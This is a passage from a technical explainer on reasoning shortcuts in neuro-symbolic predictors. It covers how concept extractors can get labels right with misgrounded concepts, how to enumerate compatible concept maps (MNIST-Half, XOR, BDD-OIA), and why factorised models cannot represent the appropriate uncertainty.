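# Making neuro-symbolic models uncertain about concepts that may be reasoning shortcuts

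## What a reasoning shortcut is and how an aware model should behave

A neuro-symbolic predictor is a machine-learning model with two parts. The first, a neural network called the concept extractor, takes an input such as a photograph and outputs probabilities for a set of concepts, which are human-readable properties of the input such as "there is a pedestrian" or "this digit is a 3". The second, a set of fixed logical rules, derives the answer, or label, from those concepts. This design suits settings where mistakes have serious consequences, because the rules can encode safety requirements and users can trace an answer back to the concepts behind it.

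Developers usually train such a model on labels alone. The concepts then get their meaning only through the answers they lead to, and several meanings may lead to the same answers. The model can therefore get every label right with concepts that do not mean what their names suggest. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

### A car that takes pedestrians for red lights

The standard example comes from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images for which a model must predict the safe driving actions. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti et al., 2024) reduces the task to three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) and one rule: the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise.

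Suppose that for some image the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, figures that Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use in their overview of the field. If the two concepts are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets 0.92. More generally, the probability of a label is the total probability of all the concept combinations from which the rules derive it:

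p(label | input) = Σ p(concepts | input), summed over the combinations that yield the label.

DeepProbLog, a widely used system of this kind, computes this sum, and training adjusts the neural network until the correct labels get high probability. The sum does not depend on whether the extractor's concepts are correct. If an image shows a pedestrian and has the label "stop", an extractor that puts all its probability on "pedestrian" gives "stop" a probability of 1. An extractor that puts it all on "red light" does the same, so both have the same training loss. An extractor that systematically mistakes pedestrians for red lights therefore gets every label right. A larger dataset does not help, because the two extractors would have the same loss even on a dataset with every possible combination of lights and pedestrians.

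This does no harm if the model is only used for stop-or-go decisions on similar roads, but it can when the concepts are reused in another task. In an example that goes back to *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), the trained extractor is used in an ambulance, with a rule that lets emergency vehicles pass red lights. When a pedestrian steps onto the road, the extractor outputs "red light" and gives "pedestrian" almost no probability, so the rule lets the ambulance drive on. Mistaking red lights for pedestrians would only delay the ambulance at junctions. Label accuracy on the original task doesn't show which of the two confusions a model has, or whether it has either.

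Shortcuts also cause less obvious damage. A user who asks why the car stopped may get the explanation "red light" on a street without traffic lights. If an engineer uses a verification tool to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, the proof covers only what the extractor labels "pedestrian". And if developers later fine-tune the model on a rule about stop signs, it may equate stop signs with its already corrupted concept of red lights.

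### Concept maps, compatible maps and shortcuts

Two assumptions make the idea precise. The first is that a function f maps each image x to a single true combination of concepts g. The second is that a function β, given by the rules, maps each g to a single label y. According to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, both assumptions hold for the common digit benchmarks and for BDD-OIA. The first assumption is easier to accept for a clean image of a handwritten digit than for a view through a windscreen at night, where no one may be able to tell whether a dark shape by the kerb is a person.

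Under these assumptions the pixels can drop out of the analysis. What matters is a concept map, a function α from the true concepts to the concepts that the model predicts. The intended map is the identity, which sends every concept to itself. A map is compatible if it gives the correct label on every training example, that is, if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every true combination g that occurs in the training data.

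A reasoning shortcut is any compatible map other than the identity.

To see the whole set at once, suppose that every image shows exactly one of the three things and that the extractor must name exactly one. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible maps. A map that turns pedestrians into green lights drops out immediately, because it changes the label from "stop" to "go". Four maps survive:

| Compatible map | A green light becomes | A red light becomes | A pedestrian becomes |
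|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (intended) | green light | red light | pedestrian |
| All red | green light | red light | red light |
| All pedestrian | green light | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Swap | green light | pedestrian | red light |

All four get the green light right, so "green light" is an identifiable concept, one whose meaning the rules and the data determine. They don't determine the meanings of "red light" and "pedestrian".

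*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* used "shortcut" for the faulty extractor, while the 2026 overview uses it for the map. This widens the term slightly, since a map can be correct on every combination in the training data and still go wrong on one that never occurred there.

A model trained on a task that has shortcuts may still learn the identity by luck. But the overview by Marconato and colleagues cites many studies in which models learned shortcuts under ordinary training conditions, so relying on luck is unwise.

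### Four causes, and the trouble with the obvious cure

The rules, the training data, the training objective and the extractor's architecture determine which shortcuts a model can learn. When a label follows from several concept combinations, the rules allow the extractor to output any of them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces this freedom to symmetries in the constraints, such as "pedestrian or red light", where swapping the two concepts leaves the label unchanged. A shortcut must also give the right label for every combination of true concepts in the training data, so each new combination can rule out some shortcuts. A training loss on labels alone does not penalise wrong concepts that yield the right label. Finally, the architecture limits which mappings from true to predicted concepts the extractor can learn. A network that reads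 two handwritten digits together can swap them without changing their sum, but one that processes each image separately cannot.

Training data can allow a reasoning shortcut or rule it out. If a model learns to read digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can get both right while reading the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training set leaves only the correct reading. The 5 must be a 5, which determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

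We can intervene on each of these causes. Several remedies need no extra labels, but they tend to remove some shortcuts and leave others. One of them penalizes the model when it can't reconstruct the input from its concepts. In the table above, this would penalize the all-red and all-pedestrian maps, which merge two different things into one, but not the swap, which loses no information.

Concept labels are the dependable remedy for reasoning shortcuts. If people mark which training images contain a pedestrian, the loss directly penalizes an extractor that mistakes pedestrians for red lights. But most datasets lack these labels, so someone has to annotate every concept in every chosen image. In the worst case, the labels must also cover every combination of concepts, because a sufficiently flexible network can fit the labeled combinations and get the rest wrong. Twenty yes-or-no concepts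 already make about a million combinations. Developers could have a large pretrained model do the labeling, but such models mislabel even basic concepts, which adds noise to training. The 2026 overview reports that concept labels removed all shortcuts on digit sums and on two visual-logic benchmarks, but not all of them on BDD-OIA.

More recent work suggests that, at least in some tasks, a model can learn the right concepts from very few labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) ties each concept to a prototype, a representative point computed from labelled examples, and assigns new inputs to concepts by their similarity to the prototypes. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept F1 score (a measure that combines missed detections with false alarms; 100% is perfect) rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task called MNIST-EvenOdd, and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task about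 coloured shapes. The theory behind the method assumes that examples of the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation. This is plausible for digits and coloured shapes, but less so for pedestrians, who can be half hidden behind a van or pushing a pram. The method also improved the concepts on BDD-OIA, but the 2026 overview does not report that it removed all the shortcuts there.

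### From avoiding shortcuts to being aware of them

If the available remedies leave some shortcuts in place, one can still ask the model to be honest about them. This is the change of aim that Marconato and colleagues proposed in 2024. They call a model shortcut-aware if it meets three requirements:

1. **Calibrated concepts.** The model is accurate and highly confident about concepts that no shortcut affects, and has low confidence in concepts that shortcuts do affect.
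2. **Accurate labels.** It still predicts the labels well, whatever shortcuts are present.
3. **No costly annotation.** It gets there without expensive measures such as dense concept labels.

Together, the requirements rule out trivial solutions, such as a model that spreads its probability evenly over all concept values. That model would be suitably uncertain about pedestrians, but it would also be uncertain about green lights, and its label predictions would be less accurate.

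Given an image of a pedestrian, a confident model that has learned the all-red map outputs "red light" with probability 1, while an aware model outputs "red light" and "pedestrian" with probability 0.5 each. Both give "stop" a probability of 1, since either concept leads to it, and both recognise green lights with full confidence. The aware model is no better at telling pedestrians from red lights, but an engineer who wants to move its extractor into an ambulance can see from its probabilities that "green light" is safe to reuse and the other two concepts are not, whereas all three look equally reliable in the confident model.

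Marconato and colleagues obtain the half-and-half model by averaging two extractors, one that follows the all-red map and one that follows the all-pedestrian map. Both get every label right, so their average does too, and it is unsure only about the concepts on which they disagree. The bears method builds on this by training an ensemble of extractors to disagree about concepts. The uncertainty must be over which of the two concepts is present, so that the label stays at "stop". Two separate coin flips, one for each concept, would come up "neither" a quarter of the time and send the car forward, so an extractor that treats its concepts as independent has difficulty expressing this uncertainty.

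Ordinary models do not already behave like this because training does not encourage them to spread probability over all the concept combinations that yield the label. When only one combination yields the label, training pushes the extractor towards it, and confidence is justified. When several do, training favours none of them, but in practice existing predictors tend to settle on one and become very confident in it.

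The drawback of the new aim is that an aware model gives up the chance of being right by luck. A model that happened to learn the identity map would be confident and correct, but under the first requirement it should still be unsure about pedestrians, because the same training data would have supported the swap equally well. Giving up that chance seems worthwhile if someone might reuse the concepts in an ambulance, but it has no benefit if nobody will ever look at them.

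### Entropy and calibration error

Entropy, H = −Σ p log p summed over the possible outcomes, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, the aware model's even split between "red light" and "pedestrian" has an entropy of 1 bit, and the confident model's output has an entropy of 0. The aim is to find the model with the highest entropy over concepts among all those that predict labels accurately. The entropy of a model's predictions can be computed without knowing the true concepts, which is convenient but means that it cannot show whether the uncertainty is justified.

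Expected calibration error, or ECE, addresses that question by comparing confidence with accuracy. One sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (size of group / number of predictions) × |accuracy − confidence|.

In a set of 100 images, half show a pedestrian and half show a red light. The confident model answers "red light" every time with confidence 1 and is right 50 times, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.5 − 1| = 0.5. The aware model has confidence 0.5 in whichever concept it names. If it is also right half the time, its ECE is 0. Unlike entropy, ECE can only be calculated with the true concepts for at least a test set.

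Measurements on real models look more like the confident case. On the full BDD-OIA task, Marconato and colleagues found that plain DeepProbLog reached an F1 score of 72% on the driving actions but only 34% on the concepts, with a concept ECE of about 0.84, close to the worst possible value of 1. Shortcuts may not explain all of the poor concept performance, because a model that scores 72% on labels also makes ordinary recognition errors, which lower its concept scores too.

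In a smaller, cleaner experiment from the same paper, MNIST-Half, the model adds two handwritten digits between 0 and 4, and only the digit 0 can be identified from the training sums. Three neuro-symbolic systems got at least 90% of the labels right but only about 43% of the digits. Their ECE was around 0.7 on the digits but only 0.01 or 0.02 on the labels, so a user who checked only how well the models' confidence in their answers matched their accuracy would have found almost nothing wrong.

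## Working out which concepts the rules and data leave open

A shortcut-aware model should be sure of some concepts and unsure of others. For small tasks, we can work out which by hand before training. This gives developers a target probability distribution over concepts for every kind of input, which they can later compare with a trained model's predictions. MNIST-Half, the digit-adding task on which three systems got the sums right but most of the digits wrong, is small enough to solve completely.

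### MNIST-Half by hand

The digits run from 0 to 4, and the training data contain only four kinds of pair: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. One network reads both digits, one image at a time, so it reads a 2 the same way wherever the 2 stands. A concept map α is then just a list of five readings, one for each digit, and there are 5⁵ = 3,125 such lists. A map is compatible if it satisfies four equations:

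α(0) + α(0) = 0
α(0) + α(1) = 1
α(2) + α(3) = 5
α(2) + α(4) = 6

The top equation forces α(0) = 0, and the next one then forces α(1) = 1. The other two leave α(2) open but tie the remaining digits to it, since α(3) = 5 − α(2) and α(4) = 6 − α(2). No reading can exceed 4, so α(2) must be at least 2. Three maps survive:

| Compatible map | 0 is read as | 1 is read as | 2 is read as | 3 is read as | 4 is read as |
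|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shortcut A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Giving each map a weight of one third yields the target. Given a 2, an aware model should assign probability 1/3 each to "2", "3" and "4". For a 3 the options are "3", "2" and "1", and for a 4 they are "4", "3" and "2". Each of these distributions has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10. The entropy is zero for 0 and 1.

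The aware model has to draw its readings of the two digits in a pair jointly. For a 2 and a 3, it should allow "2 and 3", "3 and 2" and "4 and 1", but never "4 and 3", because the sum must be 5. If it drew the two readings separately from the right distributions, they would add up to 5 only a third of the time.

In the main text of the paper that introduced bears, Marconato and colleagues call 0 the only digit in this task whose meaning the data determine, but their appendix lists both 0 and 1. The equations support the appendix, because every compatible map reads a 1 as "1". The main text may instead be describing what a model's answer reveals about the image. No compatible map reads any other digit as "0", but Shortcut B reads a 3 as "1", so even when a confident model answers "1", the image might show a 3. This would also explain why bears ensembles were uncertain about every digit except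 0. The paper measures uncertainty for each possible answer, averaged over all images, and on that measure even the ideal target is uncertain about "1".

### Why the target is a mixture of maps

The same reasoning works for any task that meets the two assumptions from the previous section, that each image has one true combination of concepts and each combination has one label. Take any extractor, however undecided, and let p(c | g) be the probability that it predicts the combination c when the true one is g, averaged over all images that show g. Marconato and colleagues prove that this is always a weighted mixture of concept maps:

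p(c | g) = Σ ω(α) · 1[α(g) = c], summed over all maps α,

where the weights ω(α) are non-negative and add up to 1, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

To prove it, one has to find weights such that, for every g and c, the maps that send g to c have a total weight of p(c | g). The paper argues that this system of equations always has a solution, since it has far more unknowns than equations. It is also possible to write a solution down. Draw a prediction for each true combination independently, and give every map the probability of coming out of that draw:

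ω(α) = Π p(α(g) | g), multiplied over all true combinations g.

If we add up these weights over all the maps that send a particular g to c, the factors for the other combinations sum to 1, leaving p(c | g).

Now suppose that the model predicts every training label with certainty. If a map with positive weight sent some training combination to concepts with a wrong label, the model would give that label at least as much probability as the map's weight. So a model with perfect labels mixes compatible maps only. (If the rules allow several labels for the same concepts, this conclusion can fail, and the best model may not be a mixture of such maps at all.)

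What remains is to choose the weights. The target is the mixture of compatible maps with the highest average entropy:

maximise Σ p(g) · H(p(· | g)), summed over the true combinations g.

The maximum uncertainty about a single g depends on its confusion set, the set of all combinations α(g) that compatible maps assign to it. Let λ(c) be the total weight of the maps that send g to c. The entropy for g is then −Σ λ(c) ln λ(c). Its maximum, reached when all the λ(c) are equal, is the logarithm of the size of the confusion set. If that set contains only g, the entropy is zero whatever the weights. Identifiable concepts therefore need no special protection, because no mixture of compatible maps can make the model uncertain about them.

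Marconato and colleagues also show that the best mixture has the same entropy as the best extractor, so searching over maps is equivalent to searching over networks. Their proof requires an extractor that can represent every mixture, and many popular models cannot do this.

An extractor cannot always maximize the entropy of every concept at once, because weights that raise it for one may lower it for another. Suppose a network has to learn three unfamiliar symbols, each standing for 0 or 1, and every training example contains all three, with the sum 1. There are three compatible maps, one for each symbol that could be the 1. A symbol's entropy is highest when its chance of being the 1 is a half, but the three chances must add up to 1. The best mixture gives each symbol a chance of a third, for an entropy of 0.64 instead of 0.69. MNIST-Half has no such conflict. Its three maps each assign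 a different value to the 2, and the same is true of the 3 and the 4, so equal weights give all three digits their maximum entropy of ln 3.

Different weights can also produce the same target. In the driving example, an equal mix of the identity and swap maps gives the same even split as an equal mix of the "all red" and "all pedestrian" maps, and so does an equal mix of all four. Because entropy is strictly concave, only one concept distribution attains the maximum, even where many sets of weights produce it. A model can therefore reach the target without covering every compatible map.

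### How the target depends on the network

It is tempting to skip the equations and look at one training example at a time. If several pairs of digits add up to the label, why not spread the probability evenly over all of them? Those pairs form the label-consistent set, and for MNIST-Half it is often larger than the confusion set:

| Training pair | Label | Label-consistent set | Confusion set for a shared network |
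|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0,1), (1,0) | (0,1) |
| 2, 3 | 5 | (1,4), (2,3), (3,2), (4,1) | (2,3), (3,2), (4,1) |
| 2, 4 | 6 | (2,4), (3,3), (4,2) | (2,4), (3,3), (4,2) |

Four pairs give the label 5, but a shared network can't use (1,4) for images of a 2 and a 3. It would have to read every 2 as "1", and then read a 4 as "5" to get 2 + 4 = 6 right. Spreading the probability evenly over all four pairs would give "1" a quarter of the probability for a 2, although the training data have ruled that reading out.

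For the label 1, an even split between (0,1) and (1,0) would make the model completely unsure whether each digit is a 0 or a 1. This uncertainty would be a mistake, because both digits are identifiable. A shared network also could not produce this split consistently, because it has to classify the 0 in 0 + 0 as "0" with certainty.

A network that takes in the whole pair at once can read (0,1) as "1 and 0" without changing how it reads (0,0), because the two pairs are different inputs. It can also read the 2 in 2 + 3 differently from the 2 in 2 + 4. Every label-consistent pair is then reachable, and the number of compatible maps on the four training pairs grows from 3 to 1 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 24. For this network, the even split over the label-consistent set *is* the right target, and 0 and 1 are no longer identifiable when they appear together.

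Which concepts a task leaves open therefore depends on the network that learns it. Even with the same rules, images and labels, uncertainty that is appropriate for one architecture is unnecessary for the other. The calculation for the shared network also assumes that it reads all images of the same digit alike. A very flexible network could memorise individual images and read one handwritten 2 as "3" and another as "4". It would then have more ways to be wrong than the three maps describe.

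### Finding the maps in larger tasks

Few tasks are small enough to solve by hand. For the rest, developers can give the equations to a solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying a set of logical conditions. The tool countrss does this, and developers can run it before training to check whether a task has shortcuts and how many. It is part of rsbench, a suite of test tasks with known shortcuts that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) present in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*.

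According to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, countrss reduces the question to #SAT, the problem of counting the solutions of a true-or-false formula. For MNIST-Half, such a reduction could use 25 true-or-false variables, one for each statement of the form "the network reads a 3 as a 2". The formula would require that every digit has exactly one reading and that every training pair gets the right sum. Each solution is then a compatible map, so the number of shortcuts is the number of solutions minus one. For larger formulas, where an exact count would take too long, the tool uses an approximate counter called ApproxMC. Its estimate lies within a chosen factor of the true number, with a probability the user can set.

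*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* takes a related route with answer set programming, a style of logic programming in which the user describes what a solution looks like and the solver lists all of them. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Let every neural output take any one of the concept values.
2. Forbid all assignments that violate a training constraint, such as α(2) + α(3) = 5.
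3. Check that the intended map is still allowed, and then forbid that one too.
4. Ask the solver for whatever is left.

Each remaining solution is a reasoning shortcut, and the user can see exactly which concepts it confuses. If no solutions remain, the task has no shortcuts.

The paper proves that the algorithm finds every shortcut and reports no false ones, but only for one-to-one maps, in which no two outputs share a concept value. On MNIST-Half, the unrestricted search finds the two shortcuts in the table above, while the one-to-one search finds none. Shortcut A reads both the 2 and the 4 as "3", and Shortcut B reads both the 1 and the 3 as "1", so neither is one-to-one. An ordinary network can still learn either of them. Unless the architecture or training forces the network to read different digits differently, developers should use the unrestricted search.

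The two searches differ again on MNIST-Even-Odd, which uses all ten digits but pairs even digits only with even ones and odd only with odd. The unrestricted search finds 35 shortcuts and the one-to-one search finds 1. Marconato and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the number at 49. For a shared network, a short calculation confirms the count of 35. The even training sums are 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. If the network reads a 6 as digit a, it must read 0 as 6 − a, 4 as 10 − a, 8 as a + 2 and 2 as 8 − a. These are all digits only if a is between 1 and 6, which gives six solutions. The odd sums (1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12) also have six. That makes 6 × 6 = 36 compatible maps, or 35 without the identity. Every digit has six possible readings, so the target entropy is ln 6, about 1.79.

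A quick test that needs no solver is also available. It exchanges two concept values in the intended map and checks whether all the training labels still come out right. If they do, the task has a shortcut. If no exchange keeps the labels right, the task may still have one. In an example from *Constraint-Based Analysis*, three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each value follows the previous one, with 0 following 2. No exchange of two values satisfies these rules, but moving all three values forward by one does.

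In theory, these methods are unlikely to scale well. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, and that counting them is #P-complete. Roughly, finding one shortcut proves that a task has them, but no known method can always rule them out quickly, and counting them is thought to be harder still.

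The reported running times look much better, at about half a second or less for each of eight benchmark tasks, including the driving tasks with 21 outputs. But the search stopped at 10,000 maps, and four of the eight tasks, including BDD-OIA, reached that cap. For the tasks without handwritten digits, the constraints came from two to eight invented examples rather than the real training sets. Fewer constraints allow more maps, so a finding of "no shortcuts" would also hold for the full data, but a large count might not. The logic puzzle Kandinsky was also cut from 18 concepts to 8, which tends to lower its count, so its result is not a safe upper or lower bound.

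The paper argues that countrss scales worse because it generates every possible vector of true concepts. By the paper's count, that is a manageable 3,125 vectors for MNIST-Half but about 387 million for the full Kandinsky task. The comparison is a little uneven, since the answer-set method avoided that number partly by shrinking the task.

A deeper limit is that the answer-set search covers only maps that assign each neural output one fixed concept value. A network that looks at a whole street scene can confuse concepts in ways these maps don't cover, for instance by mistaking pedestrians for red lights only when a green light is also in view. For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues give a number of shortcuts that is hundreds of digits long, which is too many to list.

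Finding out which concepts are open doesn't require listing the compatible maps. To learn whether a 2 could be read as a 4 in MNIST-Half, a developer can add the condition α(2) = 4 and use the solver to check whether any compatible map remains. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of a true digit and a reading, give all the confusion sets for single digits. Each check may still be hard in the worst case, but the solver can stop at the first map it finds. If a developer needs only the confusion sets, this seems a better use of the solver than counting the maps. The checks don't give the exact weights, which depend on how the maps combine the different concepts.

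### Is an even split the right target?

The equations determine which readings are possible, but not how likely each one is. If three readings fit, assigning each a probability of one third needs a separate argument.

The argument for the even split is that the training data give no reason to prefer one compatible map to another. If a model gives the identity 80% and the two shortcuts 10% each, that preference can't have come from the data. The even split also has the smallest worst-case loss. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right map, the even split's loss is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 whichever map is right. The 80/10/10 model's loss is 0.22 if the identity is right but 2.30 if one of the shortcuts is, and any other uneven split also has a loss above 1.10 for at least one of the maps.

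In Bayesian terms, though, the even split is a prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each map by the probability that map gives to the observed labels, which is 1 for compatible maps and 0 for the rest. The data therefore rule out the incompatible maps but leave the relative weights of the others unchanged, so the compatible maps end up with equal weights only if the chosen prior weighted them equally. Marconato and colleagues draw this Bayesian connection themselves, and their version requires only that the prior gives some probability to every shortcut.

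It is not clear what "equal" should apply to. Suppose every training example consists of two photographs, one of a pedestrian and one of an empty road, and the rule is to stop if either photograph shows a pedestrian. A network shared between the photographs can learn three maps that give the right label. It can classify both photographs correctly, swap them, or classify both as "pedestrian". Weighting these maps equally gives "pedestrian" a probability of 2/3 for each photograph, including the empty road. Maximising the entropy of each photograph separately gives 1/2 instead, with the weight split evenly between the correct map and the swap. Maximising the entropy of the pair gives 2/3 again. All three methods agree on MNIST-Half, so results on that benchmark cannot show which one to prefer.

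The probabilities also depend on which concepts the rules include. If "red light" and "pedestrian" are the only reasons to stop, each gets a probability of 1/2 when the input shows a pedestrian. If the rules also include "stop sign", and it is equally easy to confuse with the other two, the probability of "pedestrian" falls to 1/3, even though there is no new information about pedestrians.

Finally, developers often know more than the rules and data specify. For example, anyone who writes rules for five digits expects the network to tell all five apart. If we allow only one-to-one maps, MNIST-Half has no shortcuts left and the right target is complete certainty. On MNIST-Even-Odd, the same assumption leaves two maps, the identity and one that swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, so the six-way split becomes an even split between two readings. Such an assumption only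 helps if the network has to satisfy it, so developers who make it should build it into the training, where it can remove shortcuts. Adjusting only the target leaves the network free to read a 4 as a "3".

The even split is best seen as a reasonable default for people with no such knowledge. The confusion sets behind it are more reliable, since they follow from the rules, the data and the architecture whatever prior one chooses. In the driving example, an engineer can rely on the finding that the training data also allow "red light" for a pedestrian. The probability of 1/2 reflects ignorance about which concept is right, and is not a forecast that the extractor will be right about half of pedestrians.

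## Checking that the model can represent the uncertainty

Once developers know which concepts a task leaves open, they need a model that can represent that uncertainty. Many neuro-symbolic predictors can't, however long they train, because they make the independence assumption. Given the input, they take the probability of a combination of concepts to be the product of the probabilities of its concepts:

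p(c₁, …, cₙ | input) = p(c₁ | input) × … × p(cₙ | input).

Such a model is called factorised.

### Why most systems assume independence

The assumption reduces the number of outputs and the amount of computation. For n yes-or-no concepts, a factorised network needs only n outputs, while a network with a separate output for every combination of concepts needs 2ⁿ. For the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, that is 21 outputs instead of about two million.

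The model also has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that yield a label. In general this sum is #P-hard, as is counting shortcuts. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes one common approach, which is to compile the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. The system can then evaluate the circuit for each input in time proportional to the circuit's size. Independence reduces the computation because the circuit needs only the n concept probabilities as inputs, but the circuit can still grow exponentially with the rules. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) lists DeepProbLog, NeurASP and Scallop among the many systems that assume independence.

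When an image clearly shows one combination of concepts, a model should be certain of each concept, and a factorised model can be. Factorising becomes a problem when the model should be unsure about several concepts whose values depend on each other. This can happen because a parked van hides part of the street, or because the training data support more than one meaning of the concepts.

### The XOR task

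The simplest example is XOR MNIST, which van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) use in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*. Each input is two images of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. If one network reads both images, the only compatible maps are the identity and a swap that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

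Given a 0 followed by a 1, an aware model should therefore put half its probability on (0,1) and half on (1,0). Each digit then has a probability of 1/2 of being a 1. A factorised model with the same probabilities for the single digits has to multiply them:

| Pair | Label it yields | Aware model | Factorised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
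| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The factorised model gives the correct label a probability of only 1/2, no better than a coin flip.

No other choice of probabilities solves this. Let a and b be the probabilities that the model gives to the first and second digit being a 1. When the digits differ, the probability of the wrong label is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both terms are, which requires one of a and b to be 1 and the other to be 0. A factorised model therefore can't give the wrong label zero probability while staying uncertain about which digit is the 1.

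Van Krieken and colleagues trained a factorised model 20 times. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them learned the swap. Those 11 runs read nearly every digit wrongly and the other 9 read nearly every digit correctly, all with high confidence, so the average digit accuracy of 45% isn't a sign of uncertainty.

MNIST-Half has the same problem. If the readings of the two digits are drawn independently, 2 and 3 add up to 5 only a third of the time, and so do 2 and 4 to 6. The pairs 0 + 0 and 0 + 1 are unaffected. If all four pairs are equally common, a factorised model with the target probabilities for the single digits gives the correct label an average probability of 2/3.

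### When a factorised model is enough

The XOR result follows from the fact that a product of positive numbers is positive. If a factorised model gives each concept value in a combination a positive probability, it also gives the combination a positive probability. It can therefore assign probability 1 to a label only if every such combination yields that label.

Van Krieken and colleagues (2024) express this with implicants. An implicant fixes the values of some concepts so that they guarantee the label, whatever the other concepts are. "There is a pedestrian" is an implicant of "stop", because the car must stop whether or not there is also a red light. They prove that a factorised model is certain of a label exactly when the concepts it is certain about form an implicant of that label. The model can therefore be certain of the pedestrian and uncertain about the light, or the other way round,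 but it can't be certain that one of them is present while being uncertain which.

The 2025 paper turns this into a test by defining two degrees of awareness. A class of models is *weakly aware* if it can represent at least one mixture of the compatible maps in which every map has a positive weight. It is *completely aware* if it can represent every such mixture, whatever the weights. So that the results don't depend on the size of the network, van Krieken and colleagues consider the most powerful factorised model possible, which can assign any concept probabilities to any input.

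Their main theorem is that this model can be weakly aware only if, for every true combination in the data, the confusion set consists of all the combinations that agree with some implicant. The proof compares the combinations that get positive probability under two distributions. A mixture that gives every compatible map some weight gives positive probability to exactly the members of the confusion set. A factorised model gives it to every combination of the individual concept values it allows. If the two distributions are the same, the confusion set must contain all of those combinations. Since every member of a confusion set yields the correct label, the concepts that don't vary within the set must form an implicant.

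This gives developers a quick check. For each confusion set, count how many values each concept takes and multiply the counts. If the product is larger than the number of combinations in the set, a factorised model can't cover the set without adding combinations that don't belong there. The theorem covers yes-or-no concepts, but the argument about positive probabilities works for digits as well:

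| Input | Confusion set | Product of the counts | Size of the set | Can a factorised model cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR: 0 and 1 | (0,1), (1,0) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 | no |
| MNIST-Half: 2 and 3 | (2,3), (3,2), (4,1) | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 | no |
| MNIST-Half: 0 and 1 | (0,1) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | yes |

A factorised model passes the check if no shortcut affects the input, as in the last row. It can also pass when the rules don't use one of the concepts. In van Krieken and colleagues' example, the label equals the first of two concepts. Similarly, suppose a car must stop at red lights, and the model has a concept "rain" that the rule doesn't use. For an image with a red light, the confusion set contains "red light and rain" and "red light and no rain". A factorised model can represent this uncertainty by giving the red light a probability of 1 and rain a probability of 1/2. Such cases are of little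 practical interest, since the labels fully determine one concept and give no information about the other.

Complete awareness is rarer still. A factorised model has it if and only if every confusion set contains either one combination or two that differ in a single concept. If the stopping rule ignores both "rain" and "night", a factorised model can give each of the four combinations of weather and time a probability of 1/4, but it can't split its probability between only "rain at night" and "dry by day". This matters little for the target from the previous section, because a factorised model that can cover a confusion set exactly can also represent an even split over it. Weak awareness is therefore the more useful standard.

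Whether the model can represent the uncertainty also depends on how developers define the concepts. If "red light" and "pedestrian" are two values of a single concept, as in the table of four maps in the first section, the model doesn't multiply separate probabilities for them and can split its probability evenly between the two. A joint output layer gives every combination of concept values its own output, which does the same for all the concepts at once.

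### Why an expressive model may still pick one answer

For XOR, a joint output layer has four outputs, one for each pair of digits. It can put half its probability on (0,1) and half on (1,0), but ordinary training doesn't favor this split. The ordinary loss is −ln P, where P is the total probability of all the pairs that yield the correct label, so the loss is zero whether the probability is split evenly between these two pairs or all on one of them.

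Training isn't neutral between these solutions either. Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, studied classifiers that may give any one of several acceptable answers, which is the same mathematical problem. Their networks end in a softmax, a layer that turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the scores are free to move on their own, one step of gradient descent raises the score of an acceptable answer i by

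step size × pᵢ × (1/P − 1).

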